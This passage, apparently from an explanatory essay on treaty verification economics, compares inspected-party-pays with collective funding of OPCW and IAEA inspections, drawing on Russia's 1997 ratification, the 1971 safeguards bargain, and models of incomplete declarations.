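# Who should pay for treaty inspections: incentive effects of charging the inspected party or all members

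## What are the ways to pay for verification?

Verification is the checking, through declarations, instruments and inspections, of whether the parties to an agreement keep it. In arms control, the work often falls to an inspectorate, an international body that employs the inspectors. For example, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Negotiators can bill the inspected state or spread the cost over all members, and their choice has varied between treaties and sometimes within one. Governments would face the same choice in any agreement on advanced AI that sent inspectors into data centres, since a few states host most of the large clusters of chips used to train and run the most capable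 models.

### What the inspectorate's money buys

An inspectorate's work starts from a declaration, a state's formal statement of the sites, stocks or activities that the agreement covers. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare whether it has chemical weapons, where they are and in what quantity, along with every plant that has made them since 1946. Inspectors then visit the sites and compare what they find with the declaration. They also install monitoring instruments, and they must be present whenever a state destroys its weapons. Much of the IAEA's work consists of examining the design of nuclear plants, reviewing operating records and accounting for nuclear material.

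Verification requires spending on salaries, travel, equipment and analysis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021), the OPCW has about 500 staff and a regular budget for 2021 of €71.7 million ($86.8 million).

It is not obvious how much of that sum belongs to a particular inspection. *From Paper to Reality* (Kelle, 2007), a paper for a conference on the convention's tenth anniversary, describes how the member states argued until late 1998 over how to count an inspector's salary. States that had declared chemical weapons or plants that made them (possessor states) had to refund the cost of their own inspections, and the larger ones wanted the refundable part to be small. The member states compromised by dividing an inspector's annual base salary by 365 to get a daily rate. Other proposals would have divided it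 by the days an inspector actually works. If that were 220 days, a plausible number, the rate would have been about two-thirds higher. The member states also agreed to charge for planning and report-writing, which added ten inspector-days to each inspection of a storage or production site and eight to each inspection of a destruction site. If five inspectors spend four days at a storage depot, for example, they work 20 inspector-days on site and the state pays for 30.

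The inspected site also bears costs that never appear in the inspectorate's accounts. Its staff must escort the inspectors and prepare records, production may have to stop, and managers will want to cover or remove anything unrelated to the inspection. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, counts the possible loss of military and commercial secrets among the costs of any agreement and doubts that anyone can put a figure on it. These burdens exist under every payment rule, although the financial regulations of the OPCW (2020) provide for refunding states certain expenses that the organisation has authorised. The payment rule mainly determines who pays the inspectorate's bill, so an inspection can be expensive for the host state even if it pays no fees.

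### The payment rules in the treaty texts

Under an inspected-party-pays rule, a state pays for the inspections carried out on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies this rule to chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Under Article IV, paragraph 16, each state "shall also meet the costs of verification of storage and destruction" of the weapons it must destroy, and Article V, paragraph 19, places the same duty on owners of former production plants. In practice, the OPCW invoices the state after the inspection, and the state has 90 days to reimburse it.

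Under both paragraphs, the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states that the full membership elects, may decide that the inspected state need not pay. Another provision covers states that already inspect each other under a separate agreement. If the Council accepts those inspections as good enough and limits the OPCW to complementary checks, all members share the cost of the checks. This provision clearly suited the United States and the Soviet Union, which had signed a bilateral chemical weapons agreement in 1990, although that agreement was still not in force when Krass wrote.

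Under collective funding, all members pay for all inspections through a common budget. This is the default in the same convention: Article VIII, paragraph 7, charges the OPCW's costs to all members except as Articles IV and V provide. Each member's share is based on an adjusted version of the UN scale of assessments, the table that sets each state's share of the UN budget. Article VI, which opens the civilian chemical industry to inspection, has no cost clause, so its inspections fall under the default. A state therefore pays nothing extra when OPCW inspectors visit its chemical factories, but it pays for every visit they make to its weapons depots.

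Kelle points out that any costs the possessor states kept off their invoices fell on the regular budget, and so on all members. The quarrel about dividing by 365 was essentially about which costs the inspected party should pay and which all members should share.

IAEA members collectively pay for almost all nuclear safeguards, the agency's checks on civilian nuclear material. Article XIV of the IAEA Statute classes the cost of safeguards as an administrative expense, which members share on a scale that follows UN principles. Members contribute whether they have dozens of reactors or none. The Statute also allows for other funding, since the agency's board must deduct any sums it can recover under particular safeguards agreements before members share the remaining cost.

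Another option is to charge the state that requests an inspection. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any place in another member state where it suspects a violation. The Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarter majority. If the Council later concludes that the requester abused the right, it must consider whether that state should bear any of the cost. This is a weak form of requester-pays, because the Council may decide not to charge the state, and the clause does not apply to a state that made its request in good faith but turned out to be wrong.

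Under their treaties on nuclear missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's bases themselves instead of using a separate inspectorate. Each side sent its own inspectors and supplied escorts for the other's, so each bore part of the cost of every visit. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) counts both roles as American expenses. For five accords then under negotiation or awaiting ratification, it forecast one-time costs to the United States of $0.6 billion to $3.0 billion and further costs of $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion a year. Those totals include scrapping weapons and rearranging bases. The estimates for inspections were probably too high, since Krass compared early estimates with experience and found that on-site inspection had consistently cost less than predicted.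 Each government also paid for its own satellites to watch the other, but both had bought them mainly for military intelligence and did not consider them a cost of arms control.

The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, which opened for signature in 2017, comes close to the chemical model. Article 9 divides the cost of meetings among the participating states on an adjusted UN scale, but the costs of the verified elimination of a nuclear weapons programme "should be borne by the States Parties to which they apply". "Should" is normally weaker than "shall", the usual word for a legal duty, which the paragraph on meetings uses. The clause may also reach further than its drafters intended, because it covers all verification that Article 4 requires, and Article 4 obliges a state that has given up its weapons to accept IAEA safeguards afterwards. Read literally, the clause means that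 such a state should pay for inspections that the IAEA's members otherwise fund together.

### How a scale turns a budget into national shares

The UN scale starts from each state's share of world national income, reduces it for poor and heavily indebted states, and then applies a floor of 0.001% and a ceiling of 22%. An inspectorate that borrows the scale has to adjust it because its members differ from the UN's. The simplest method is to divide each member's percentage by the total for all members. If the members' percentages add up to 98, a state with 2% on the UN scale pays 2/98, or 2.04%, of the inspectorate's budget. This is the state's assessed contribution, the share of a common budget that it is legally bound to pay.

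The percentage does not apply to the whole budget. The OPCW takes account of the reimbursements and other income that it expects, so that

assessed contribution = adjusted share × (budget − expected reimbursements − other income).

US invoices for inspections of its own weapons sites have varied far more than its assessed contribution. The invoices fell from €3.5 million in fiscal year 2018 to €352,000 in 2019, while the assessment hardly changed. The Congressional Research Service puts the US share of the budget at 22%, which would be €15.8 million of the €71.7 million budget for 2021. The assessment was €14.8 million, and reimbursements, surpluses from earlier years and similar items would account for the difference.

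Members can also adjust a scale to protect poorer states. IAEA members adopt a scale for each year's budget, the latest being the *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). Arrangements drawn up by the IAEA (1980) divide each member's contribution into a safeguards part and a part for everything else. For the safeguards part, an IAEA resolution from the same year put most members whose income per head was less than a third of the average in the fifteen richest into a separate group, and raised the rates of all the others in proportion to cover the balance. A scale of this kind is based on ability to pay, so a state's contribution is related to the number of reactors or weapons depots on its territory only so far as richer states have more of them.

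### What one more inspection costs each state

A state's marginal charge, meaning what it pays for one more inspection or one more declared site, is a better predictor of its behavior than its total contribution. Suppose an inspection adds $100,000 to the inspectorate's bill. The inspected state has a 2% share of the common budget, and two other members have shares of 22% and 0.5%.

| Rule | Inspected state (2% share) | Member with a 22% share | Member with a 0.5% share |
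|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected-party-pays | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Collective funding | $2,000 | $22,000 | $500 |
| Requester-pays after abuse, if the 22% member made the request and pays in full | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Each side bears part, if the 22% member inspects and the two split the cost evenly | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

Moving from inspected-party-pays to collective funding here cuts the inspected state's charge to a fiftieth, but the size of the cut depends on which state is inspected. If inspectors visited the member with the 22% share, its charge would fall from $100,000 to $22,000, while the charge for the member with 0.5% would fall to $500. So collective funding gives the least relief to states that are both heavily inspected and rich.

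Declaring a site can commit a state to repeated inspections. If each visit costs $100,000 and inspectors come three times a year for ten years, the state pays $3 million when the inspected party is charged, but only $60,000 when all members share the cost and its share is 2%.

The inspected state in the example also bears costs at the site. If escorts and lost production amount to $40,000 per visit, a visit costs the state $140,000 when the inspected party pays and $42,000 under collective funding. The difference is still $98,000, but the ratio falls from fifty, counting fees alone, to a little over three. The $100,000 fee also need not equal what the inspectorate spends on the visit. Inspectors draw their salaries whether they travel or not, and when members freeze the common budget, an extra visit to one state may displace a visit to another without changing anyone's contribution.

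Still, differences of this size could plausibly change behaviour. A government deciding whether to join will multiply the marginal charge by the number of inspections it expects, and Russia, with the largest declared stock of chemical weapons, did object to the cost. Once a state has joined, it must decide how much to declare, knowing that each additional site may bring more invoices. The division of costs could also affect how much inspection takes place, because a member that pays $500 towards a $100,000 visit has little reason to ask whether the visit is worth $100,000, though the member that pays $22,000 might. The inspectorate has to collect either large invoices from a few states or assessments of varying size from nearly two hundred, and some states will pay late or not at all. Its findings also have to stay independent of whoever pays, which is a concern both when the inspected state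 pays and when one rich member supplies a fifth of the budget. Finally, members will ask whether the division is fair. A poor state with a large arsenal would pay little under a scale based on national income, but could pay much more under risk-creator-pays, the principle that states should pay for verification in proportion to the risk their activities create.

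## Does charging inspected states deter them from joining?

A government deciding whether to join an agreement compares its position inside with its position outside. Membership brings security, because rivals accept the same limits, and sometimes trade. Against these the government must set the cost of compliance, such as scrapping weapons or closing plants, and whatever it pays for inspections. It will join if

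security and trade benefits − cost of compliance − inspection bill > value of staying outside.

The right-hand side can be negative, for instance when members impose sanctions on states that stay out.

An inspection bill can keep a state out of a treaty only if the state would gain from joining with free inspections, but by less than the bill. For example, a state might expect to pay $4 million a year under inspected-party-pays and 2% of that, or $80,000, under collective funding. The choice of rule changes its decision only if its gain from joining, before inspection fees, is between $80,000 and $4 million a year. If it would gain $50 million, it joins under either rule, and if it would lose $50 million, it stays out even when inspections are free.

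A cost that a state would bear with or without the treaty is no reason to stay out, although politicians may well cite it as one. An example is the cost of destroying weapons that the government would destroy anyway. Uncertainty about the size of a fee can make a small fee matter more. Governments often ratify before the inspectorate sends its first invoice, and a finance ministry that cannot tell whether the bill will be $4 million or $40 million may plan for the larger figure.

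Collective funding lowers the inspected state's bill by making other members pay part of it. A member with a 22% share pays $880,000 of that $4 million whether or not inspectors ever visit it, so its own surplus falls.

### Russia's ratification of the chemical weapons treaty

Russia is the best case to examine because it complained about what inspections would cost it before it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It held about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and signed the treaty in 1993. President Boris Yeltsin sent the treaty to the Duma, the lower house of parliament, in March 1997. On 25 April, four days before the treaty entered into force, the Duma postponed ratification until the autumn.

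In *Letter from the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, the Russian ambassador Grigory Berdennikov (1997) forwarded the Duma's appeal explaining itself to the treaty's members. The deputies blamed Russia's economic situation. They asked the members to consider longer deadlines for destroying the stockpile, a way of paying for inspections that would reduce the burden on the inspected state, and Russia's interest in converting former weapons plants to civilian use. They also wanted substantially more financial aid, and said their decision on ratification would depend partly on how the members dealt with these issues. Another official translation, which Lavrov (1997) sent to the United Nations in *Letter dated 9 May 1997 from the Permanent Representative*, attributes the difficulties "solely" to the economy.

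The appeal asks only for a lighter burden. The Jamestown Foundation's *Duma Puts Off Ratification of Chemical Weapons Ban*, a bulletin from the same week, overstated the request by listing among the Duma's apparent conditions that Russia should not have to pay for verification at all.

By the autumn of 1997, José Mauricio Bustani, the first Director-General of the OPCW, considered Russian ratification his highest priority. In *Statement by José Mauricio Bustani, Director-General of the OPCW*, Bustani (1997) told a UN committee on 16 October that the Duma had four concerns, in this order: funding for destruction, with the risk of missing the deadline; the cost of verification; the conversion of old weapons plants; and Russia's standing in the organisation. He estimated that Russia would probably have to reimburse the OPCW no more than $3 million to $4 million for inspections in 1998, and that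 its regular contribution would most likely not exceed $4 million. The inspection estimate assumed that his staff had the right number of Russian sites, that the destruction schedule had not changed and that inspectors could save money by visiting sites in sequence.

Bustani also pointed out that Russian law already required the destruction of the stockpile, so ratification would add only the cost of belonging to the OPCW. Staying out would mean destroying the weapons without foreign help and probably under economic sanctions. Eight days later, Yeltsin made a similar argument in his *Address by the President of the Russian Federation to the State Duma* (1997), which the OPCW circulated to its members. He wrote that Russia would have to destroy its weapons in any case and that its losses outside the treaty would far exceed what it would spend and pay as a member, which is practically the joining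 condition.

On 31 October the Duma approved the treaty by 288 votes to 75, with two abstentions. RFE/RL (1997), a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that a deputy foreign minister warned during the debate that refusal could lead to sanctions against Russia's chemical industry. But its fuller report three days later (RFE/RL 1997) attributed the result mainly to two government concessions. The prime minister promised $86 million for destruction in the 1998 budget, up from $13 million, and deputies obtained guarantees that Russia could withdraw if economic problems made the treaty impossible to carry out.

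The Arms Control Association's *Russia and Iran Join CWC; Membership Total Reaches 104* (1997) gives the total cost of destruction, on Russian estimates, as $5 billion to $6 billion. It also puts American aid for destroying the weapons and dismantling the plants at $194.1 million through fiscal year 1998. Set beside these sums, the inspection bill is small:

| Item | Amount | Multiple of a $4 million bill |
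|---|---|---|
| Inspection bill for 1998, upper estimate | $4 million | 1 |
| Regular OPCW contribution for 1998, upper estimate | $4 million | 1 |
| Destruction budget for 1998, original plan | $13 million | 3 |
| Destruction budget for 1998, as promised to the Duma | $86 million | about 21 |
| US aid through fiscal year 1998 | $194.1 million | about 49 |
| Total cost of destruction | $5–6 billion | 1,250–1,500 |

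Russia's inspection bills over ten years at the 1998 rate would have come to $30 million to $40 million, less than 1% of the cost of destroying its stockpile. The actual bills were bound to be higher, because Russia had not yet begun destroying the stockpile and inspectors must be present whenever a state does so. Even at ten times the 1998 rate, the fees would have been 5% to 8% of the cost of destruction, less than the 20% or more that Yeltsin expected foreign governments to pay.

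Russia could presumably have found the money for the fee, since the government later found another $73 million to win the vote, roughly eighteen times the upper estimate of the inspection bill. The fee looks larger next to the original budget, which set aside $13 million for destroying the weapons. The inspection bill and the regular contribution together could have reached $8 million, so a deputy who compared the two sums that autumn had some reason to object to paying foreign inspectors.

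The timing is also evidence against the fee being a real deterrent. Russia ratified on 5 November, before the OPCW's members had decided which inspection costs a state must reimburse. They were due to take up the question at a conference on 1–5 December, and because membership takes effect 30 days after ratification, Russia could vote only on the last day. If the fee had been decisive, Russia should have waited for the outcome. Bustani's estimate may have reassured some deputies, who had no official figure in April, but that would suggest uncertainty about the cost had deterred them more than the cost itself.

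There is good evidence that the complaint reflected a larger worry about the cost of destroying the weapons, which a lower inspection bill would not have eased. In The Moscow Times' *Chemical Arms Treaty Finally Sent To Duma*, Lyubov Oleinik, a deputy whose constituency had one of the largest weapons dumps, said that arguments over the $5 billion cost could delay ratification. Regional governors feared that part of it would come out of their own budgets, and the upper house had already rejected one draft of the destruction law for that reason. The British specialist Julian Perry-Robinson thought that much of the money would go on hospitals, schools and other local projects. Just before the upper house voted, RFE/RL reported that deputies from some of the affected regions were encouraged by a promise that 60% of the destruction funds would go to infrastructure in the areas where the weapons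 were stored.

The complaint was also a bargaining claim. The OPCW's members could make Russia's destruction plants cheaper only by sending money, but they could also bill Russia for fewer inspection costs. It made sense for the Duma to ask for this while the other members still wanted Russia to join. A state in that position has reason to exaggerate how much the fees deter it, since members will cut a fee only for a state they believe might otherwise stay out.

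Russia remained interested in the fee after ratifying. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russian CWC Ratification* (1997) reproduces a statement of 6 November in which the Foreign Ministry promised that Russia would take a most active part in the December conference because its decisions affected Russian economic interests. Yeltsin had told the deputies that Russia could influence how the treaty worked in practice only from inside, so the fee may even have given Russia a reason to join sooner.

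All this suggests that the inspection bill contributed, at most, to a delay of about six months. Russia missed the first elections to the Executive Council as a result, and Russians could not work as inspectors until it ratified.

### The bargain over nuclear safeguards in 1970–71

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Between June 1970 and March 1971, a committee of nearly 50 states negotiated a model safeguards agreement. The committee also had to settle who would pay for the safeguards, which one delegate called "the most thorny issue" still open, according to an IAEA record from 1970.

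Werner Ungerer, who represented West Germany in Vienna, recalled in *Safeguards* (1971) that the states most concerned about money were those that had not signed the treaty, together with a number of developing countries that had joined it. Several states with large nuclear industries had signed but would ratify only after a satisfactory agreement on safeguards. They worried about interference in their plants and about discrimination, because states with nuclear weapons would not have to accept the same inspections. If inspection costs deterred states from joining, the states with the most reactors should have complained most about them, but by Ungerer's account they did not.

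Collective funding had moved the objection over cost from the inspected states to other contributors. The IAEA already paid for safeguards from its common budget, so the industrial states did not have to fear large bills. But IAEA members that had declined to join the treaty faced a share of its inspection costs, and developing countries with hardly any nuclear industry would have paid mostly for inspections of other countries' reactors.

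Under the settlement summarised in the IAEA's *Ready for Negotiation* (1971), a member state and the agency would each bear their own costs of carrying out an agreement, and the agency would continue to pay for safeguards from its regular budget. Members with low incomes per head would get relief in the scale of contributions, and the few NPT members outside the agency would reimburse it. According to Ungerer, the relief would in practice hold developing countries' contributions to safeguards at their 1971 level.

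The industrial states got limits on the amount of inspection. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, writing in the same collection as Ungerer, explained that the agreement set a maximum number of inspector-days for each class of plant. A small research reactor might receive one inspection a year, while a commercial plant handling plutonium could receive several inspector-years, enough for continuous access. Such a ceiling saves the common budget some money, but for the inspected state it mainly limits the burdens at the site.

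Ungerer believed that failure in the committee would have impeded ratification in several countries, and he may well have been right about the package as a whole. By March 1971, 63 states without nuclear weapons had ratified the treaty and another 33 had signed it. But West Germany did not ratify until 1975 and Japan did not until 1976, years after the question of who would pay had been settled, so that question cannot have been the last obstacle.

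None of this proves that the industrial states would have agreed to a rule that charged the inspected party. Such a rule would have charged states that had given up nuclear weapons, but not for most of the plants in states that kept them. West Germany and Japan could probably have afforded the fees, but they would have had a new reason to call the treaty discriminatory. The joining condition is expressed in sums of money, so it leaves out this kind of objection.

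### Is there any measured effect?

No one has measured how an inspection fee affects the number of states that join a treaty, and doing so would be hard. A treaty normally applies the same payment rule to all its members from the start, so researchers would usually have to compare different treaties. If they compared the chemical and nuclear treaties, they would have to separate the effect of the payment rule from the treaties' other differences, and only a handful of states could receive large bills.

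The early membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives some indication of whether charging deters states from joining. Planners had expected only three states, including Russia, to declare chemical weapons. By October 1997, Bustani reported, seven states had declared either weapons or the capability to produce them, not yet including Russia. All seven had accepted the inspected-party-pays rule before the list of reimbursable costs was decided.

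A count of members leaves out any state that the fee deterred from joining. In November 1997 the Arms Control Association listed Egypt, Iraq, Israel and Syria among the states that were still not members. Iraq joined in 2009 and Syria in 2013. Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, and Israel cites the threats in its region. Free inspections seem very unlikely to have persuaded either Egypt or Israel to join.

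Reactor licensing in the United States is a domestic comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and it bills applicants by the hour for reviewing their designs. Under the 2024 ADVANCE Act, applicants for advanced reactors pay a lower rate that covers the reviewers' pay but excludes most overheads. This rate took effect in October 2025 and is roughly half the ordinary one. The OPCW's members similarly disagreed about how much of an inspector's salary to include in the invoice.

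Congress evidently believed that fees discourage applicants, but the fee cut is too recent to show whether that is true. Demand for electricity was also rising and the federal government was pushing for faster licensing, so an increase in applications would not by itself show that the lower fee had worked. Applying for a reactor licence is also only loosely analogous to joining an arms treaty. A company applies because it wants to build a reactor, and the fee adds to the cost of that project. A state that joins a treaty accepts limits on itself in return for limits on others, and it may gain a great deal even if it builds nothing.

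### Waivers, caps and withheld trade

Treaty members can address the objection without entirely abandoning the rule that the inspected party pays. The most direct way is to excuse a state that cannot afford the fee, as the OPCW's Executive Council has the power to do.

Syria shows how messy such relief can be. It joined in October 2013, during a civil war, under an agreement between the United States and Russia that averted American missile strikes. Under that threat, Syria was very unlikely to stay out over an inspection bill. In *Statement Delivered by Mr Husamuddin Alla*, Alla (2013), a Syrian deputy minister, told the Council in November that his country could not pay for destroying its weapons or for verification and inspection. He cited economic difficulties, sanctions and the population's basic needs, and said that Syria had taken this position from the beginning.

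The OPCW seems to have expected that Syria would be unable to pay. Malik Ellahi, an adviser to the Director-General, told Reuters that Syria was broke and that its inability to pay "was part of the deal". His remarks appear in Firstpost's *OPCW has only one month's worth of money for Syrian nuclear disarmament* (2013), which is about chemical weapons despite its headline. Other states had accepted in advance that they would have to provide the money, so Syria never had to choose between paying and staying out.

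In the OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), the Council asked the Director-General to set up a trust fund for destroying the weapons abroad and invited members to contribute voluntarily. It left Syria liable for verification costs and stated in the last paragraph that the decision set no precedent. That disclaimer was prudent, because if poverty automatically cancelled the bill, every possessor state would have a reason to plead poverty, and Russia could have done so credibly in 1997.

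Relief of this kind also needs a reliable source of money. Firstpost reported that most staff costs for the Syrian mission would come out of the OPCW's regular budget, which members fund collectively. The special fund had only €4 million in late October, and the organisation thought it could cover its staff for the mission only until the end of November. The generous terms also did not secure lasting cooperation. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Council refers to more than 11 years of obstruction by the former Syrian government.

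A cap would suit states that can pay but fear an open-ended commitment. Members could set a maximum annual invoice for each state and cover anything above it from the common budget. In the earlier example, a government that feared a bill of $40 million could decide whether to join knowing that it would never pay more than $4 million. The 1971 nuclear agreement capped inspection days and poor members' contributions, rather than invoices, for a similar purpose. Once a state reaches its cap, however, further inspections cost it almost nothing extra, and the other members pay for them.

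Members can also leave the fee unchanged and make it more expensive to stay outside the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to supply the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-members, and in 2000 the ban was extended to a second list, which includes chemicals with ordinary industrial uses. During the 1997 debate on US ratification, 53 chemical executives warned that they could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales if the Senate rejected the treaty, according to a congressional record on GovInfo. Lost sales on that scale would have been many times larger than the invoices of a few million euros that the United States would have to pay for inspections of its own large stockpile if it joined.

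Withholding trade costs the inspectorate nothing, but it works only if enough of the trade takes place among members. By October 1997 the convention had 100 members, and Bustani said it covered the overwhelming majority of the world's chemical industry. Exclusion from this trade was therefore a serious threat to Russia. The first few states to join a new agreement could not make such a threat, so they would have to offer something else to any of them that faced a heavy inspection bill.

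## Does charging inspected states deter full declarations?

Charging a member state for its own inspections gives it a reason to leave sites out of its declaration. How much the fee matters depends on what else the state would lose by declaring a site and how risky it would be to hide it.

### When declaring costs less than hiding

A state that declares a site pays a fee, f, which is the sum of all the invoices the site will bring. It bears a burden, k, from hosting inspectors. It may also suffer a loss from exposure, e, because other states learn about the site and it may have to give up whatever it kept there. A state that hides the site pays nothing unless someone discovers it. If the chance of detection is p and the penalty is s (sanctions, lost trade, loss of trust), the expected cost of hiding is p × s. The state will declare if

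f + k + e < p × s.

Suppose a government runs a secret weapons site. Declaring it would cost $8 million, made up of a $1 million inspection fee, a $2 million burden from hosting the inspection and a $5 million loss from exposure. Hiding it carries a 30% chance of detection and a $20 million penalty if detected, for an average cost of $6 million, so the government hides it. If inspections were free, declaring would still cost $7 million, and the government would still hide the site.

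Now suppose officials find a forgotten dump of shells on a military range. The fee and the burden are the same as before, but the shells have no military value and the state loses nothing by revealing them. The expected penalty for keeping quiet is 2.5. Declaring the dump costs 3 with the fee and 2 without it, so the fee alone makes the state better off hiding it.

| | Secret weapons site | Forgotten dump |
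|---|---|---|
| Fee (f) | 1 | 1 |
| Burden of hosting (k) | 2 | 2 |
| Loss from exposure (e) | 5 | 0 |
| Cost of declaring with the fee | 8 | 3 |
| Cost of declaring without the fee | 7 | 2 |
| Expected cost of hiding (p × s) | 6 | 2.5 |
| Choice with the fee | Hide | Hide |
| Choice without the fee | Hide | Declare |

The fee changes the decision only when the expected penalty lies between the cost of declaring without the fee and the cost with it. That range is equally wide for the weapons site (7 to 8) and the dump (2 to 3), but real dumps are likely to fall inside it more often. A government that hides a weapons programme is weighing its security, and perhaps its survival, against sanctions that could cripple its economy. The cost of declaring and the expected penalty may each run to hundreds of millions of dollars, and they will seldom be within $1 million of each other. For a dump,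 the fee is a third of the cost of declaring, so fees should matter most for sites of little military value.

The fee also adds f/s to the chance of detection that inspectors need to achieve. At the weapons site, the state would declare if that chance were above 0.35 with free inspections, or above 0.40 with the fee. Members would probably impose a smaller penalty for failing to declare a neglected dump. If the penalty were 5, the fee would raise the necessary chance from 0.40 to 0.60, and buried shells are hard to find.

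Collective funding would have almost the same effect here as free inspections. Even a state that paid 22% of the common budget would declare the dump, at a cost of 2.22. A state would do the same at any share below half.

A thorough declaration has advantages that the inequality leaves out. *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) points out that inspectors who notice inconsistencies at a chemical plant can ask for clarification, which may lead them into other parts of the plant. A state with a record of accurate declarations may also be able to answer a suspicion without undergoing a challenge inspection. An incomplete declaration can therefore make hosting more burdensome at the sites the state did declare. This effect is strongest where other records can expose the omission. For example, importers and exporters of certain chemicals both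 declare the quantities they trade, so an omission by one may show up in the other's figures, but a dump that nobody has touched for decades leaves no such record.

The model also treats the state as a single decision-maker. If the ministry that knows about the dump has to pay the invoices from its own budget, while the whole country would bear any sanctions, the ministry has more reason than the government to keep quiet.

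### What the economics of self-reporting adds

Economists have studied a similar decision, whether people and firms that break the law will report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an authority that examines a fraction p of the population and imposes a fine s on the offenders it finds. An offender may instead confess and pay a smaller sum, r, but will do so only if r is no more than p × s. With a fine of 20 and a 0.3 chance of examination, r can be at most 6. If the authority sets r equal to p × s, confessing costs as much as the expected fine, so the same people commit offences as before, but the authority saves the cost of examining those who confess. Arun Malik independently analysed self-reporting by polluters in a 1993 article.

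A state that declares its chemical weapons on joining the treaty commits no offence and pays no fine, so r is zero. But a fee on declared sites acts as a fine for declaring. At the forgotten dump, the total burden of declaring can't exceed the expected penalty of 2.5, or the state will do better to stay silent. Hosting the inspectors takes up 2 of that, so the fee can be at most 0.5. If members charge 1, they must either reduce the other burdens or spend more on finding undeclared dumps.

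Even without a fee, honesty is also less attractive under the treaty than in the model. Kaplow and Shavell assume that an offender who confesses escapes examination. In their version with several kinds of offence, the authority concentrates on people who report having done nothing wrong. Arms inspectors mostly examine what states have declared. Kelle (1999), in *Problems and Prospects of CWC Implementation After the Fourth Session*, counts 460 OPCW inspections by the end of April 1999, all of them following from members' declarations. Inspectors have good reason to do this, since they must monitor the weapons until the state has destroyed them. But a state that declares a site makes inspection certain instead of possible, and under inspected-party-pays it also pays for the inspection.

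Kaplow and Shavell give three reasons why many offenders do not come forward. The reduction in the penalty may be too small, some offenders may know that they are unlikely to be caught, and others may misjudge the risk or not realise that they have broken a rule. For example, a firm may not know that a chemical it uses is listed as toxic. This kind of ignorance is probably common with old weapons, because records disappear and the people who buried the shells die.

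A fee can also discourage a state from looking for things it would have to declare. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) studied firms that audit their own compliance with environmental rules. Commentators had suggested that firms do too few of these audits because they fear regulators will use the findings against them. The same reasoning applies to a state deciding whether to survey its old firing ranges. Suppose a survey has a one-in-five chance of finding a dump like the one above, and members would punish an overlooked dump as severely as a hidden one. If inspections are free, finding and declaring the dump saves the state 0.5, so the survey is worth up to 0.1, or $100,000. With the fee, the state would hide any dump it found and risk the same punishment as if it had overlooked it, so the survey is worth nothing.

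Members would probably be more lenient towards a state that honestly did not know about a dump. That is fair, but it gives states even less reason to search. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making a firm's fine depend on how hard it investigated. Since a regulator may be unable to observe that effort, they also examine visible signs of it. An inspectorate could similarly treat an overlooked dump more leniently if the state could show records of a serious survey.

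### The first declarations under the chemical treaty

By October 1997, seven states had come forward under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than the three that planners had assumed. This does not necessarily contradict the model, because the planners counted only states with weapons (Russia, the United States and one they did not name), while Bustani's seven included states that declared only a capability to make them.

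Kelle names India, Russia, South Korea and the United States as the first four states to declare stockpiles. Russia was not yet a member in October 1997, so only three of the seven could have declared actual weapons. On a like-for-like count that includes Russia, four states declared stockpiles where planners had assumed three, which is a much smaller surprise.

The planning assumption was also not an estimate of how many states would declare if inspections were free. If five states would have done so and four did under the fee, the fee would have deterred one, even though the total still exceeded the plan. The count also includes only states that came forward, and it records states, while the model concerns individual sites. A government could declare its main depots, leave out a dump, and still be counted among the seven.

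Declarations of old and abandoned weapons are a better place to look for an effect, because most of these weapons have little military value. By late April 1999, eight states had declared 54 such sites. Members were still arguing about who should pay to inspect some of them, so the prospect of a fee evidently did not stop every state from declaring. The number of sites those states knew about but left out is unknown. A proper test would compare, under each payment rule, the sites that states declared with those that were discovered in other ways.

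States also failed to declare things that would have cost them no fee. Two years after the treaty entered into force, 29 members had not submitted their initial declarations. The United States had still not declared its chemical industry, although all members share the cost of industry inspections. Kelle reports that Germany, speaking for the European Union, complained about the consequences. With a large chemical industry missing from the declarations, EU countries had received 64% of the 1998 inspections of plants handling chemicals on the treaty's second list and 54% of those for the third. The complaint shows that states mind the burden of hosting inspectors even when they aren't charged for the inspections. Slow legislation or poor administration can also leave large gaps in declarations, which researchers would have to separate from any effect of the fee.

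### Libya, Syria and Albania

If cost deters full declarations, states that made incomplete ones should show some sign of it. Libya joined the treaty in early 2004 and declared 23.62 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Kelle. After rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government declared a small additional quantity of mustard agent and several hundred munitions that his government had left out. The undeclared munitions were at the same desert depot as the declared stockpile. OPCW inspectors were already travelling there, so a full declaration would have added little to Libya's invoices, which makes the fee a poor explanation for the omission.

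Syria's case is more serious. The Trench's *OPCW*, a web page on the members' 2021 conference, notes that they voted that April to suspend Syria's rights and privileges until it dealt with 19 outstanding issues in its initial declaration. Syria had told the Executive Council in 2013 that it could not pay for verification, but a state that does not expect to pay its invoices has little reason to hide sites to avoid them. If Syria expected to pay only a tenth of any bill, a fee of 1 would count as 0.1 in its decision.

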